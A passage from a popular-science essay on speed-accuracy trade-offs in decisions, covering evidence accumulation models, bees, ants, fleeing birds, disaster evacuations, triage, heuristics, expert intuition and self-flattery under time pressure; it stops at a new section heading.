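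But the participants did not lean far enough. When the signal came too early for them to have seen anything useful, they should always have given the better-paid answer, but they fell well short of that. Monkeys did better in an earlier experiment, where they earned one or two drops of juice for judging which way dots were moving. They leaned towards the two-drop answer by almost exactly the best amount, though they had the same time to look on every trial. According to *Can Monkeys Choose Optimally When Faced with Noisy Stimuli and Unequal Rewards?*, shifting the starting point is the best policy when the chooser decides when to stop and the difficulty stays constant.

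Insects that look like wasps may benefit when predators have to decide quickly. Many hoverflies are yellow and black, but a bird with time to look could easily tell them from wasps. Chittka, Skorupski and Raine (2009), in *Speed–accuracy tradeoffs in animal decision making*, suggest that the fly might escape while the bird was making sure. They predict that a bird short of time should avoid all wasp-like insects, missing some harmless meals but not getting stung.

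### Buying accuracy with effort

The walker could also listen harder. Suppose that concentrating makes each sound point to the correct path 80% of the time, but tires her as much as an extra 0.1 hours of walking per sound. When sounds come every 0.01 hours, concentrating is not worth it, because she loses the equivalent of 0.31 hours on average if she concentrates and acts on the first sound, but 0.30 if she waits for a lead of four without concentrating. When sounds come every 0.05 hours, she loses 0.35 hours if she concentrates and 0.45 if she doesn't, so she should concentrate. Her accuracy therefore falls from 84% to 80% as sounds become less frequent, whereas it would fall to 60% if she couldn't concentrate.

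de Froment, Rubenstein and Levin (2014), in *An Extra Dimension to Decision-Making in Animals*, built this choice into Wald's method. In their simulations, individuals who could vary their effort spent more of it, and less time, as time became more expensive. Whenever the cost of time moved away from the level that the others were adapted to, the flexible individuals had higher fitness and made more correct decisions. Haste therefore need not mean carelessness. If an animal decides faster and makes no more mistakes, it may be working harder.

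The paper proposes ways to test this. Bumblebees can warm themselves without moving their wings, and warmth speeds up the light-sensing cells of other insects, so bees foraging in dim light should use more energy on heat when delay becomes riskier. Zebrafish begin fights with displays and later bite. Under the same conditions, they should start biting sooner, because a bite reveals more about an opponent's strength than a display does.

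Experiments on people give some support. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* fitted an accumulation model to people's speed and errors on a task in which some trials contained conflicting information. Larger rewards made participants gather evidence faster and decide on a smaller margin of evidence, while larger penalties made them require a larger margin. The researchers inferred effort from the model rather than measuring it, but a single setting for caution could not have produced both changes.

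### When being right is not what pays

The walker loses an hour whenever she takes the wrong path, but a bird choosing between two bushes loses only the difference between them, because it eats whatever it finds. If one bush has ten berries and the other five, the bird loses five berries by choosing wrong, but if they have ten and nine, it loses only one. Suppose each look takes as long as eating a twentieth of a berry and is right 60% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, the bird should keep looking until one bush leads by four looks in the first case and act on its first look in the second.

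If both bushes have ten berries, the choices are equally good, and any time spent choosing is wasted. A bird waiting for a lead of four would need 16 looks on average for one to arise by chance, compared with 13 if one bush were better.

Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, argue that most decisions in nature are like the bird's. Laboratory experiments usually reward only correct answers, so it makes sense to maximise accuracy in them, but natural selection should usually have favoured a good balance between speed and the value of what an animal ends up with. They make an exception for life-or-death decisions, such as whether to flee. For other choices, the bird could adjust its margin to the stakes only if it already knew roughly how much the bushes differed, which is what it is trying to find out.

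An alternative model is based on how honeybee swarms choose a nest site. The modelled swarm soon picks at random between two equally good options, but stays undecided between two equally poor ones, which leaves time for something better to turn up.

Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget agree on the goal but not the mechanism. In *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* (2016), they show that ordinary accumulation is the best strategy for choices like the bird's, provided the margins shrink over time and reflect what the chooser already knows about the likely rewards. The margins should shrink because a bird that has looked for a long time without seeing a clear lead has learned that the bushes are probably much alike. *Time-varying decision boundaries*, which calculates the best stopping rule for choices made in steps like these, finds that whether margins should change over time depends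 on how hard the decisions are and how long the chooser has to wait between them.

If value matters, choosers should decide faster between two good options than between two poor ones, even when the difference is the same. They lose more by waiting when the food is better, for instance because a rival might take it. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* reports an experiment in which people chose the brightest of three grey patches. In the key trials, all three were equally bright, and response times depended on how bright they were. The paper also reports foraging experiments with a slime mould, which has no brain. The test on people is indirect, because a brighter patch was worth no more to them and may have been easier to see.

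### Bees that slow down when mistakes hurt

Bumblebees can visit up to 5,000 flowers a day, so an extra second at each would add nearly an hour and a half. In 2003 Lars Chittka, Adrian Dyer and two colleagues tested bumblebees on a virtual meadow of coloured flowers. Dyer describes the experiment in *What can bees teach us about speed shopping?* (Fresh Science). Some bees consistently chose quickly and made many mistakes, while others were slow and accurate. When the researchers put bitter quinine in the wrong flowers, the bees slowed down and made fewer mistakes.

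Practice alone would not explain this, since it might make bees more accurate but should also make them quicker. Chittka and colleagues also report that the trade-off appears when the colours are similar and disappears when they are easy to tell apart. The accumulation model predicts this, because a bee that is almost sure after one look gains little from a second.

An animal's mistakes are a poor guide to what it can perceive. After long training, bees match humans at telling similar colours apart, but in the field they can do more than ten times worse. Chittka and colleagues think this is often a sensible choice, since a bee that visits the wrong flower usually loses only a little nectar. They suggest it may also explain how some orchids that produce no nectar survive, despite looking only roughly like flowers that do. Mice also give up accuracy for speed. Mice trained to keep sniffing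 until a buzzer sounded identified smells better the longer they sniffed. Those that could choose for themselves sniffed briefly and did worse, perhaps because a guess would earn the reward half the time anyway.

Quinine made all the bees more careful, but the hasty ones stayed hastier. Kalburge and colleagues found the same in people, whose ranking by haste stayed much the same from one round to the next, whatever the penalty for a mistake. Natural selection could keep both kinds of bee if neither does better everywhere. A fast bee may collect more per hour than a careful one where wrong flowers are merely empty, but less where they are harmful.

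### Ants choosing a nest

An ant colony can accumulate evidence without any single ant doing so. When rock ants need a new home, scouts inspect possible sites and lead nestmates, one at a time, to the ones they like. Once a site holds enough ants, called a quorum, the scouts switch to carrying the rest of the colony there, which is faster. In *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues compare this with monkey brains, where separate groups of nerve cells build up activity for each option until one group reaches a threshold.

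In 2003 Nigel Franks and colleagues watched ant colonies choose nests in good and harsh conditions. In harsh conditions the colonies used a smaller quorum, meaning they needed fewer ants before moving, so they decided sooner but less accurately. They made more mistakes because they required less evidence. They did not need a higher opinion of any nest to decide sooner, since a smaller quorum has the same effect.

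A colony can also put in more effort by sending out more scouts. In *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, more scouts made the simulated colony both faster and more accurate, as we would expect from de Froment and colleagues' argument. In some settings of the model, though, extra scouts made decisions faster but less accurate.

### When the quick decisions are the accurate ones

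Some animals appear to escape the trade-off. A Scientific American article reports that honeybees' accurate decisions were not the slow ones, which its authors had not expected. *Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making* discusses rapid decisions that also seem to escape it. Rats can identify a smell from a single sniff lasting about 300 milliseconds, and further sniffing does not help, even when the smells are hard to tell apart. Archerfish watch falling prey and turn towards the place where it will land, and their slower turns are no more accurate than their fast ones.

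The sniffing rats and the turning fish may get all the useful evidence at once, so waiting adds nothing, while the honeybees may have faced a mixture of easy and hard choices. Suppose our walker always waits for a lead of two. In a wood where the sounds are right 90% of the time, she needs about two and a half sounds and is wrong only 1% of the time. In the wood with echoes, she needs about four and is wrong 31% of the time. Across both woods, her quick decisions would usually be right, although in either wood she would be more accurate if she waited longer. To see the trade-off, a researcher has to change how careful the chooser is while keeping the evidence the same, as the quinine experiment did.

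Better evidence can also improve accuracy without taking more time. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* found that colonies chose better when the available nests differed in more ways, especially in brightness, but took no longer to choose. If the walker still waited for a lead of two, but each sound were right 70% of the time instead of 60%, her accuracy would rise from 69% to 84% and she would need slightly fewer sounds on average.

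### Wild parents choosing a chick

In most of these studies, researchers decided what counted as a mistake. Caro, Villareal and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making in the wild*, filmed 62 wild great tits in the Netherlands choosing which chick to feed. For a week beforehand, they had given the parents of half the broods extra food, worth about a fifth of what the brood needed. At least one chick starved in 41% of those broods and 82% of the others. The researchers then swapped chicks between nests so that every pair had six or seven unfamiliar chicks with a similar range of sizes, and fed half the chicks by hand until they were full.

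Across 1,508 feeding visits, parents typically took two seconds to choose which chick to feed, though a few took about a minute. 95% of the time, they fed a chick that was begging at least as hard as its nestmates. On 29% of visits, they put the food in one chick's mouth and then moved it to another. After a switch, they took longer to choose on the next visit, several minutes later.

Parents who had received no extra food took longer to choose, even though all parents now faced similar chicks. Caro and colleagues call these the urgent cases and conclude that hardship made these parents put accuracy before speed. The accumulation model allows for this, because hardship can make both delays and mistakes more harmful. A parent with a starving brood loses more by feeding the wrong chick, so it should look for longer unless the harm from delay has grown even more. But the study had no single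 correct choice, so it can't show whether the slower parents chose better. They may have been slower because they were tired or still reacting to a bad week. The difference also varied between mothers and fathers. In visits where a parent fed one of the hungriest-looking chicks without moving the food, mothers were faster than fathers among parents without extra food, while fathers were faster among parents with it.

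Parents also took longer when they fed a smaller chick, a more distant one or one that was begging less. If those choices were mistakes, the slower decisions were worse, which is the opposite of the usual trade-off. But the choices may instead have been difficult or deliberate.

Caro and colleagues calculate that if parents took three seconds longer on every visit, a brood would get 242 meals over an eight-hour day instead of 248. Their calculation treats the visits as consecutive, but the two parents forage at the same time, so the loss would be closer to three meals.

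Over the two weeks after filming, slow parents were more likely than fast ones to lose chicks if they had received no extra food, but less likely if they had. This would make sense if speed matters most when food is short, yet the parents without extra food, who had the most reason to hurry, took longer to decide. The result comes from 32 broods and from decisions filmed on a single day, and parents struggling for other reasons might have been both slow and unable to keep their chicks alive.

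## When quick decisions beat careful ones

A great tit loses very little by taking three more seconds to choose which chick to feed, but it may die if it takes three more seconds to decide whether a shape overhead is a hawk. Its best response to the shape can therefore be to flee at once, even though it will often flee from something harmless. A quick decision can also be best because it is as accurate as a slow one. An experienced chess player may see the right move at once, and ten more minutes of thought would only confirm it. Showing that quick decisions are useful despite mistakes does not show that they are accurate, so the two claims need separate tests.

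### When to stop eating and run

In 1986 the biologists Ronald Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill modelled how close an animal should let a predator come before fleeing. Staying becomes more dangerous as the predator approaches (Cooper, Samia and Blumstein, 2015, *FEAR, Spontaneity, and Artifact in Economic Escape Theory*). But an animal that leaves gives up food or a chance to mate, and it loses more the earlier it goes. Ydenberg and Dill predicted that it would flee at the distance where the danger of staying equals the loss from leaving.

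Suppose a fox walks towards a feeding bird, which eats one seed for every metre the fox covers. If the fox catches it, the bird loses the equivalent of 1,000 seeds. If the bird leaves when the fox is 10 metres away, the fox has a 25% chance of catching it, and that chance halves with every extra five metres between them.

| Distance at which the bird leaves | Chance that the fox catches it | Average loss from the danger, in seeds | Seeds given up | Total loss |
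|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | 0.4% | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| 35 metres | 0.8% | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| 30 metres | 1.6% | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| 25 metres | 3.1% | 31 | 25 | 56 |
| 20 metres | 6.3% | 63 | 20 | 83 |

In Ydenberg and Dill's model, the bird flees when the fox is about 26 metres away, where the two losses are equal. It would do better to flee at about 36 metres, because letting the fox come from 31 metres to 26 gains it five seeds but adds about 13 seeds' worth of danger. In a later model, published by Cooper and William Frederick in 2007, the animal flees at the distance that leaves it best off overall. The two models usually give the same predictions about what makes an animal flee earlier or later. If food were worth twice as much to this bird, for example, it would let the fox come another four or five metres closer in both models.

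This bird knows that it is watching a fox, but a real one often has to decide before it is sure. Waiting may then also tell it whether it needs to leave. Suppose that at 30 metres it could let the animal come five metres closer, then leave unless it had recognised the animal as harmless. Waiting would add about 16 seeds' worth of danger. The bird would gain five seeds for certain, and another 25 if the animal proved harmless. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the bird has more than about a 42% chance of learning that it is safe. If the chance is lower, it should flee immediately.

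### Birds that leave early

Researchers usually act as the predator themselves, because many animals flee from people and a person can walk at a steady speed. Hundreds of studies support the models' predictions, according to Cooper and colleagues. Animals flee from further away when the person approaches fast or directly, and let the person come closer when fleeing would mean leaving food or company. Blumstein, Samia and Cooper (2016) report in *Escape behavior* that hunted impala and kudu flee from further away than unhunted ones. Waterbirds in Norway took flight when a boat was 145 metres away on average, with individual distances from 10 to 519 metres, according to *Water body type and group size affect the flight initiation distance*.

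The models predict whether the distance will grow or shrink, but not the distance itself, because nobody knows how much fitness a bird loses with each metre. Lagos, Ebensperger and Herberstein (2014), in *A quantitative test of the 'economic' and 'optimal' models of escape behaviour*, tried to measure this, using the chance of survival as a proxy for fitness. The danger rose as the predator came closer, as both models assume, but along a different curve from the repeated halving in the fox example. Blumstein and colleagues think one of the experiment's curves is mislabelled, so the experiment doesn't settle which model is better.

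Watching a predator may also put an animal at a disadvantage, since it can't feed properly while it watches. In 2010 Blumstein proposed that animals should therefore leave soon after they notice a predator. *Birds Flush Early and Avoid the Rush* (Samia and Blumstein, 2015) tested this on 178 species in the United States and Australia. Observers walked towards birds at half a metre per second, marking where each bird noticed them and where it fled. A bird can't flee from a person it hasn't noticed, so even random flight distances would be longer for birds that noticed the person sooner. To allow for this, Samia and Blumstein compared the birds with a random pattern. The birds fled significantly earlier than chance would predict in 140 species (79%), and later in only four.

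The birds typically left when the person had covered a little under a quarter of the distance. A bird that noticed someone 40 metres away would flee at about 31 metres, after watching for 18 seconds. It might leave because watching interrupts its meal, or because someone who has kept coming for 18 seconds looks more dangerous. Lizards give some support to the first explanation. Most of the lizards researchers have studied wait for prey to come to them, so they can watch a predator without losing food, and they don't consistently leave early.

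There is less evidence that leaving late kills. Blumstein and colleagues reported that pigeons that let people come closer were more likely to be killed by predators on their way home, but those pigeons may have differed in other ways. Redshanks, which are wading birds, have very little time to escape when a sparrowhawk attacks. In *Intraflock variation in the speed of escape-flight response on attack*, most of a flock took off within a quarter of a second of the first bird, and all were flying within 0.7 seconds. *Testing domains of danger in the selfish herd* found that the redshanks the hawks targeted had been twice as slow to escape as their neighbours. However, the targeted birds also stood further from other birds, and once the analysis included spacing, slowness no longer helped to explain which birds the hawks chose.

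An animal can learn something about a possible threat in a fraction of a second. In *Very short delays prior to escape from potential predators may function efficiently*, Cresswell, Butler and colleagues (2009) flew a model sparrowhawk or a model woodpigeon at feeding chaffinches, which often froze before they fled. Birds that had seen the hawk were more watchful when they went back to feeding, so they had told the two apart, even when they had only 0.29 seconds on average to assess the model.

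### How often they are wrong

Animals that flee on weak evidence make many mistakes. More than half of the alarms in greylag goose flocks happen when no predator is near, according to The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none*. Among semipalmated sandpipers and willow tits, harmless things trigger more than three-quarters of responses. A greylag goose loses an average of 19 minutes of feeding to each false alarm.

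Nesse's smoke detector principle predicts many false alarms, and the sandpipers offer a way to test whether their number depends on how much energy each one uses. The birds double their weight before migrating, so taking off uses more energy as the weeks pass, and they give fewer false alarms later in this period. Getting used to harmless noises could also explain the decline, but Beauchamp (2010), in *Determinants of false alarms in staging flocks of semipalmated sandpipers*, points out that it would not explain why false alarms were also more common in dim light and in larger flocks. The effect of flock size is hard to interpret, though, because falcons attacked the larger flocks more often.

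One bird's false alarm can make a whole flock take off. Gray and Webster describe in *False alarms and information transmission in grouping animals* how some groups limit the spread of such mistakes by responding only when enough members do, much as rock ants wait for a quorum. Redshanks take off at once if several birds fly up together. If only one does, the others look around first, so they avoid some wasted flights but respond later when the threat is real.

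### Leaving a threatened building

Disaster survivors often say they lived because they acted at once. Many may be right, but some people who acted at once died and can't be interviewed. Interviews with survivors can show why people delay, but to find out whether delay kills, researchers have to compare survivors with people who died.

After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed 803 randomly chosen survivors by telephone. In the north tower, half of those from the lower floors had started to leave within about three minutes, and half of those nearer the damage within about five. Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, found that people took longer to leave if they first looked for more information or did more things. People who thought the situation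 was more serious also took longer.

Where people were when the planes hit mattered more than how fast they moved. Investigators placed 1,355 of the 1,466 occupants who died in the north tower at or above the floors the plane struck. No stairway remained open there, so no decision after the impact could have saved them. In the south tower, people had 16 minutes before the second plane hit, and most of those on the upper floors got below the impact floors in that time. Of the 624 occupants who died there, 617 were still at or above those floors. People who left early did so on weak evidence, since hardly anyone expected a second plane and they had heard an announcement that the building was safe.

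### The 2011 tsunami

After a tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the company Weathernews surveyed 5,296 people online, and 1,998 of the responses described someone who had died. Its *Great East Japan Disaster* (2011) reports that survivors started to leave an average of 19 minutes after the earthquake, and those who died an average of 21 minutes after it. Weathernews concluded that the line between life and death lay at about 20 minutes, but two averages so close together can't show that.

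In *A Study on Evacuation Behaviors in the 2011 Great Japan Earthquake*, Yun and Hamada (2012) analysed 522 survivors and 631 dead or missing people from the flooded areas in the same survey. The table leaves out people whose departure time was unknown.

| | Survivors | Dead or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Never left | 11% | 48% |
| Left within ten minutes, as a share of those who left | 56% | 54% |

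Leaving mattered far more than leaving quickly. Leonard, Matsuo and Murakami's *Tsunami Evacuation* puts the survival rate in the flooded areas at 96%. Combined with the table, this implies that about 15% of those who stayed died, compared with a little over 2% of those who left. These figures are rough because the survey relied on witnesses for what the dead had done and had no departure time for 280 of them. Some of those who never left may have been too frail to go.

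Yun and Hamada (2014), in *Influencing Factors on the Fatality Rate*, compared areas and found that tsunami death rates rose with the height of the wave, how soon it arrived and the distance to safety. Starting later had little influence, perhaps because a delay is harmless if it still leaves enough time to reach high ground. Suppose the wave comes after 30 minutes and high ground is 12 minutes' walk away. People who leave after two minutes or 15 minutes survive, but those who leave after 20 die. Nobody on the shore knew when the wave would arrive, though, so leaving at once was still sensible.

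Staying was often a considered decision. The most common reason given for why people who died had not left was that they thought they were safe, in some cases because earlier tsunamis had done little damage. In the city of Ishinomaki, where few people left, more died than in other places with the same depth of flooding, according to *An Analysis of Fatality Ratios and the Factors That Affected Human Fatalities*. Goto (2020), in *Features of Tsunami Evacuation of Organizations and Individuals*, found that residents of one part of the city died at a higher rate than the staff of organisations there, who behaved very differently. The staff were presumably younger and fitter than many residents, which could explain some of the difference.

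Many people also left safety too soon. Among the dead who had reached a shelter and whose later movements witnesses knew, 60% had gone back into the danger zone, compared with fewer than a quarter of survivors. They most often went back to look for their families, and some thought the danger was over when the first wave drew back.

### Where haste killed

In January 1989 the pilots of a British Midland airliner felt a violent vibration and noticed smoke. They quickly throttled back the right-hand engine and then shut it down, but the left-hand one had failed. The aircraft crashed near the English village of Kegworth, killing 47 people. The plane could fly on one engine, so they had time to check which was damaged. The investigators concluded that the pilots had reacted too soon.

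Hurried evacuation can also do more harm than the danger it is meant to avoid. When the 2011 tsunami damaged the Fukushima nuclear plant, officials rushed patients out of nearby hospitals and nursing homes. Koichi Tanigawa and colleagues reported in 2012 that more than 50 patients had died during or soon after the move, probably from cold, dehydration and worsening illnesses. A few days' preparation might have saved many of them.

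Emergency crews face the same choice when there are many casualties, and they accept some mistakes to save time. Under START, a common American method, a rescuer spends less than a minute on each person. Anyone who can walk has to wait. Among the rest, people who are breathing go first if they take more than 30 breaths a minute, have poor circulation or can't follow a simple command. After a train crash in California in 2002, Christopher Kahn and colleagues compared the priority crews had given 148 casualties with how badly hurt they proved to be. The crews had ranked 79 too high and three too low.

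Ranking an injured person too low may kill her, so it seems sensible to rank people too high when in doubt. This makes less sense when there are few surgeons, because each lightly injured person they see delays treatment for a dying one. In 2002, Eric Frykberg compared ten terrorist bombings and found that the critically injured died at a higher rate when a larger share of casualties had been ranked too high. The bombings differed in many other ways, but this pattern is what we would expect if false alarms use up scarce treatment.

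### Rules that do better by ignoring things

Alarm calls and triage rules save time but reduce accuracy. In 2009 Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued that quick rules, which they call fast-and-frugal heuristics, can also predict more accurately than careful ones, even when there is no need to save time or effort. This can happen because a method that fits past cases closely also fits chance details that won't recur.

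Suppose Tom and Mary gather berries from many bushes. Half the bushes have 8 berries on average and half have 12, but on any day each bush is equally likely to have 4 more or 4 fewer than its average. Tom expects every bush to have 10 berries, the average across all of them. Mary keeps a separate average for each bush and expects to find that many berries there.

Statisticians often score predictions by averaging the squared errors, which makes large misses count for more. Lower scores are better. After two visits to each bush, Mary's averages fit what she has seen much better than Tom's single number does, with a score of 8 against his 20. On the next visit, her score is 24 and his is still 20. Tom predicts better, although he has ignored most of what he saw, because Mary has mistaken two days of luck for a property of the bush.

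| Past visits to each bush | Tom's score on the next visit | Mary's score | Mary's score if she moves each average towards 10 by the best amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 18.0 |
| 8 | 20 | 18 | 17.3 |
| 16 | 20 | 17 | 16.8 |

Tom's advantage disappears after four visits. It would disappear sooner if the bushes differed more, because he ignores real differences as well as accidental ones.

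Real heuristics use a little more information than Tom does. Todd, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *Evolutionary cognitive psychology*, describe one called Take The Best, for choosing between two options, for example when judging which of two cities is larger. It checks the most reliable cue first, such as whether each city is a capital. If only one is, it picks that city and stops. Otherwise, it checks the next most reliable cue.

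In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on 20 real data sets against multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together. On the cases used to set up the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and Take The Best 75%. On new cases, Take The Best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, although Take The Best looked up only about a third of the cues. Todd and colleagues explain that the rule suits problems where the cues can be ranked so that each matters much more than the next.

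Such rules also depend on cues keeping the same meaning. Choosing the fruit one recognises works where people mostly talk about fruit that is good to eat, but it could be fatal where some fruits are famous for being poisonous. Recognition alone doesn't distinguish these situations, so using the rule safely requires knowing which one applies.

Critics reply that Take The Best was compared with a weak method, ordinary regression, which lacks what statisticians call regularisation. The last column of the table shows how regularisation helps. After two visits, Mary does best if she moves each average two-thirds of the way towards 10, and she then does better than both Tom and her own unadjusted averages. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues found that several more complex methods did about as well as Take The Best at judging which German cities were larger. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and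 Bradley Love showed that some heuristics, including Take The Best, amount to regularisation pushed to its limit. In their tests an intermediate amount usually predicted best, which suggests that it is better to give weak information less weight than to ignore it.

This reply undermines the claim that ignoring information is good in itself. It does little to weaken the practical case for the heuristics, since a gain of one or two percentage points may not be worth the time it takes to look up three times as many cues. Todd and colleagues, who helped develop the heuristics, cite experiments in which people used them more when information was expensive or slow to get.

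### Rules made for another world

A rule that works well in nature can look foolish in a laboratory. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (2014) that most experiments remove two features of the places where animals evolved: conditions change, and good or bad conditions tend to last for a while.

Birds, insects and fish prefer a food they found when hungry to an equally good one they found when well fed, and some prefer it even to a better one. This is a mistake in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when the animal is hungry. In the wild, an animal is usually hungry because conditions are poor, and poor conditions tend to last. A food it found then is one it can rely on when a wrong choice would be most dangerous. Fawcett and colleagues cite simulations in which this bias evolves if conditions change slowly and animals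 can't observe them directly.

They acknowledge that such an explanation is easy to invent after the fact. They propose comparing species, and expect stronger biases in animals that live on tightly clumped, short-lived food such as fruit or nectar than in grazing animals, whose food is stable and widespread. In one such bias, an animal's response to a reward depends on whether earlier rewards were better or worse. Researchers have found it in honeybees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads or pigeons. Without measurements of how much each species' food supply fluctuates, these findings neither support the theory nor refute it.

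### What experts see at once

Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders in the 1980s about difficult decisions. The commanders said they had seldom compared options. They had usually recognised the kind of fire, thought of a suitable action and taken it. In one well-known case, a lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the room felt too hot and the fire too quiet. The fire was in the basement, and moments later the floor collapsed.

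These stories also come from survivors, and a commander who had ordered his crew out of a sound building would have less reason to remember it. The interviews did not measure how often quick decisions were right. Chess allows a better test, because strong players and computers can judge each move. In 1988 Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall compared games at normal speed with games in which players had about six seconds per move. Move quality fell among weaker players but hardly at all among masters.

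A master's first idea is much better than a beginner's, but thinking longer still helps strong chess players. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters made more and bigger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones. In a 2012 study by Jerad Moxley and colleagues, players thought aloud while choosing a move. Both experts and weaker players ended up choosing better moves, on average, than the first ones they mentioned.

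In 2009 Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long been sceptical of expert intuition, agreed on when to trust it. The situation must have regular patterns, and the expert must have been able to learn them through long practice with prompt feedback. An anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient reacts, but a radiologist who overlooks a tumour may never find out, so he can read scans for twenty years without learning which of his quick judgments are wrong. His confidence can grow with practice even when his accuracy doesn't, so it doesn't show whether he is right.

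### Does it help to think about something else?

A stronger claim is that people choose better if they don't think about the choice at all. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and three colleagues had 80 students read about four imaginary cars, one of which had clearly more good points than the rest. Some students read four facts about each car and others read twelve. Half the students then thought about the cars for four minutes, while the others solved anagrams. Among students given twelve facts, about 60% of those who solved anagrams chose the best car, compared with about a quarter of those who thought about the cars. Dijksterhuis concluded that people weigh complicated choices better unconsciously.

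Each group had only about 20 students, so the difference between the two percentages has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people, under the conditions that earlier research suggested were most likely to produce an advantage for distraction, and found none. When they combined the results of earlier studies, the advantage appeared mainly in small ones, as happens when journals publish small studies that find an effect but not those that don't. They concluded that there was no reliable evidence for the advantage.

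Even if the effect were real, it wouldn't show that quick decisions are better, because the distracted students took as long as the others. At most, it would show that people can make up their minds while doing something else.

### When another look is worth it

Checking again is worthwhile when the increase in the chance of being right, multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, is greater than the harm done by the delay. Suppose a minute's checking would raise a pilot's chance of shutting down the faulty engine from 90% to 99%, and a mistake would cause a crash. He should check unless the delay adds more than 9 percentage points to the chance of a crash, and with one engine still working, it adds far less.

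Quick decisions are best when delay soon becomes dangerous and a mistake is easy to undo. Someone who climbs a hill because of a false tsunami warning can walk back down an hour later, but moving a patient who is too ill to travel does harm that nobody can undo. Quick decisions are also best when more thought would lead to the same choice, as with easy choices, or when a person has seen too few similar cases to learn anything more precise than a simple rule. Long practice with feedback makes more choices easy.

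People can sometimes do the slow thinking before an emergency by practising what to do. This may help, but Yun and Hamada's survey from 2011 doesn't support the idea. Where witnesses or survivors described a person's preparation, 62% of the dead had prepared in some way, such as by learning an evacuation route, compared with 41% of the survivors. This may be because older people prepared more and were also less able to escape. Yun and Hamada also suggest that the drills may have been the wrong ones, since nearly all were for earthquakes and fires.

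## Whether haste makes self-serving judgment worse

Haste could make self-serving judgment worse or better. People in a hurry usually go with the first answer that occurs to them. If their first answer to "Was it my fault?" is nearly always no, they should flatter themselves most when they are rushed, and a few minutes' thought should correct them. But a student who blames the examiner may need those few minutes to remember an odd question and persuade himself that it was unfair. If a friend demanded an answer on the spot, he might just admit that he hadn't revised.

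Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is quick and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and takes effort. They disagree about whether slow thinking corrects self-serving judgments or produces them.

### What each view predicts

Suppose the student is in fact poor at maths. He judges himself by recalling past results, 60% of them bad, and keeps a running count, as the walker at the fork did with sounds. Each good result adds one and each bad result subtracts one, so an unbiased count falls by 0.2 per result on average.

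If his vanity is a reflex, he starts the count at two in his own favour and then counts honestly. If it is a product of thought, he starts at zero but explains away half of his bad results. Of every ten results he recalls, four are good and six are bad, so in the second case four raise the count and only three lower it.

| Results recalled | Average count if vanity is a reflex | Average count if vanity takes thought |
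|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | +1 |
| 20 | −2 | +2 |

Hurrying people, or giving them something else to think about, reduces the number of results they consider. This should raise their opinion of themselves if self-flattery is automatic and lower it if self-flattery takes thought.

He may also do both, starting with a lead and explaining away some of the bad results. More thought then lowers his opinion of himself if he explains away fewer than a third of them, and raises it if he explains away more. At a third, extra time makes no difference, because 40% of results raise the count and 40% still lower it. So people may be vain even if an experimenter finds that hurrying them doesn't change how vain they are.

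### Quick descriptions of oneself

In *Desirable responding triggered by affect* (1987), the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Karen Levitt showed people adjectives on a screen and had them answer "me" or "not me". Another word appeared beside each adjective, either an emotional one such as "blood" or a dull one such as "lake". People described themselves in more flattering terms when the neighbouring word was emotional. Paulhus and Levitt called this automatic egotism.

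An emotional word may upset people as well as distract them, so the result doesn't show that a shortage of attention was the cause. But in 1989 Paulhus, Peter Graf and Mark Van Selst found a similar shift when people did a second task while answering. *Social Threat and Cognitive Load Magnify Self-Enhancement and Attenuate Self-Deprecation* (Beer, Chester and Hughes, 2013) also reports that people under mental load flattered themselves more and belittled themselves less.

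Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, gave 120 students a short general-knowledge test, with the answers printed at the bottom of the page for half of them. The students then predicted their scores on a second test without answers. Some had to memorise twelve different numbers, and others had to memorise twelve identical ones, which was easier. The table shows how far the average prediction exceeded the average score.

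| Numbers to memorise | Saw the answers to the first test | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve different | 47 points | 16 points |
| Twelve identical | 31 points | 6 points |

Forgetting to allow for the answers they had seen could explain only part of the distracted students' error, because distraction also added about ten points of error among students who had seen no answers. Distraction didn't lower the scores, so the extra error came from the predictions. These figures are rough, because each group had only 30 students.

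Modesty may take effort too. If a woman privately thinks she is clever but tones this down in company, a distracting task could make her sound vainer without changing what she believes. Pontari and Schlenker (2000), in *The influence of cognitive load on self-presentation*, had introverts and extraverts act as either an introvert or an extravert in an interview. They propose that mental load can spoil a difficult performance but can also help, by taking people's minds off their own faults.

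An experiment that William Swann and colleagues published in 1990 comes closer to testing judgment, because participants had to make a choice rather than describe themselves. They all had a low opinion of themselves, and chose between meeting someone who had judged them favourably and someone who had judged them unfavourably. Those who chose in a hurry, or while memorising a number, tended to prefer the favourable judge, while those with time to think tended to prefer the one who shared their low opinion. Thinking seems to have curbed an initial preference for praise, though the low opinion participants then relied on may have been wrong.

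### Cheating for money

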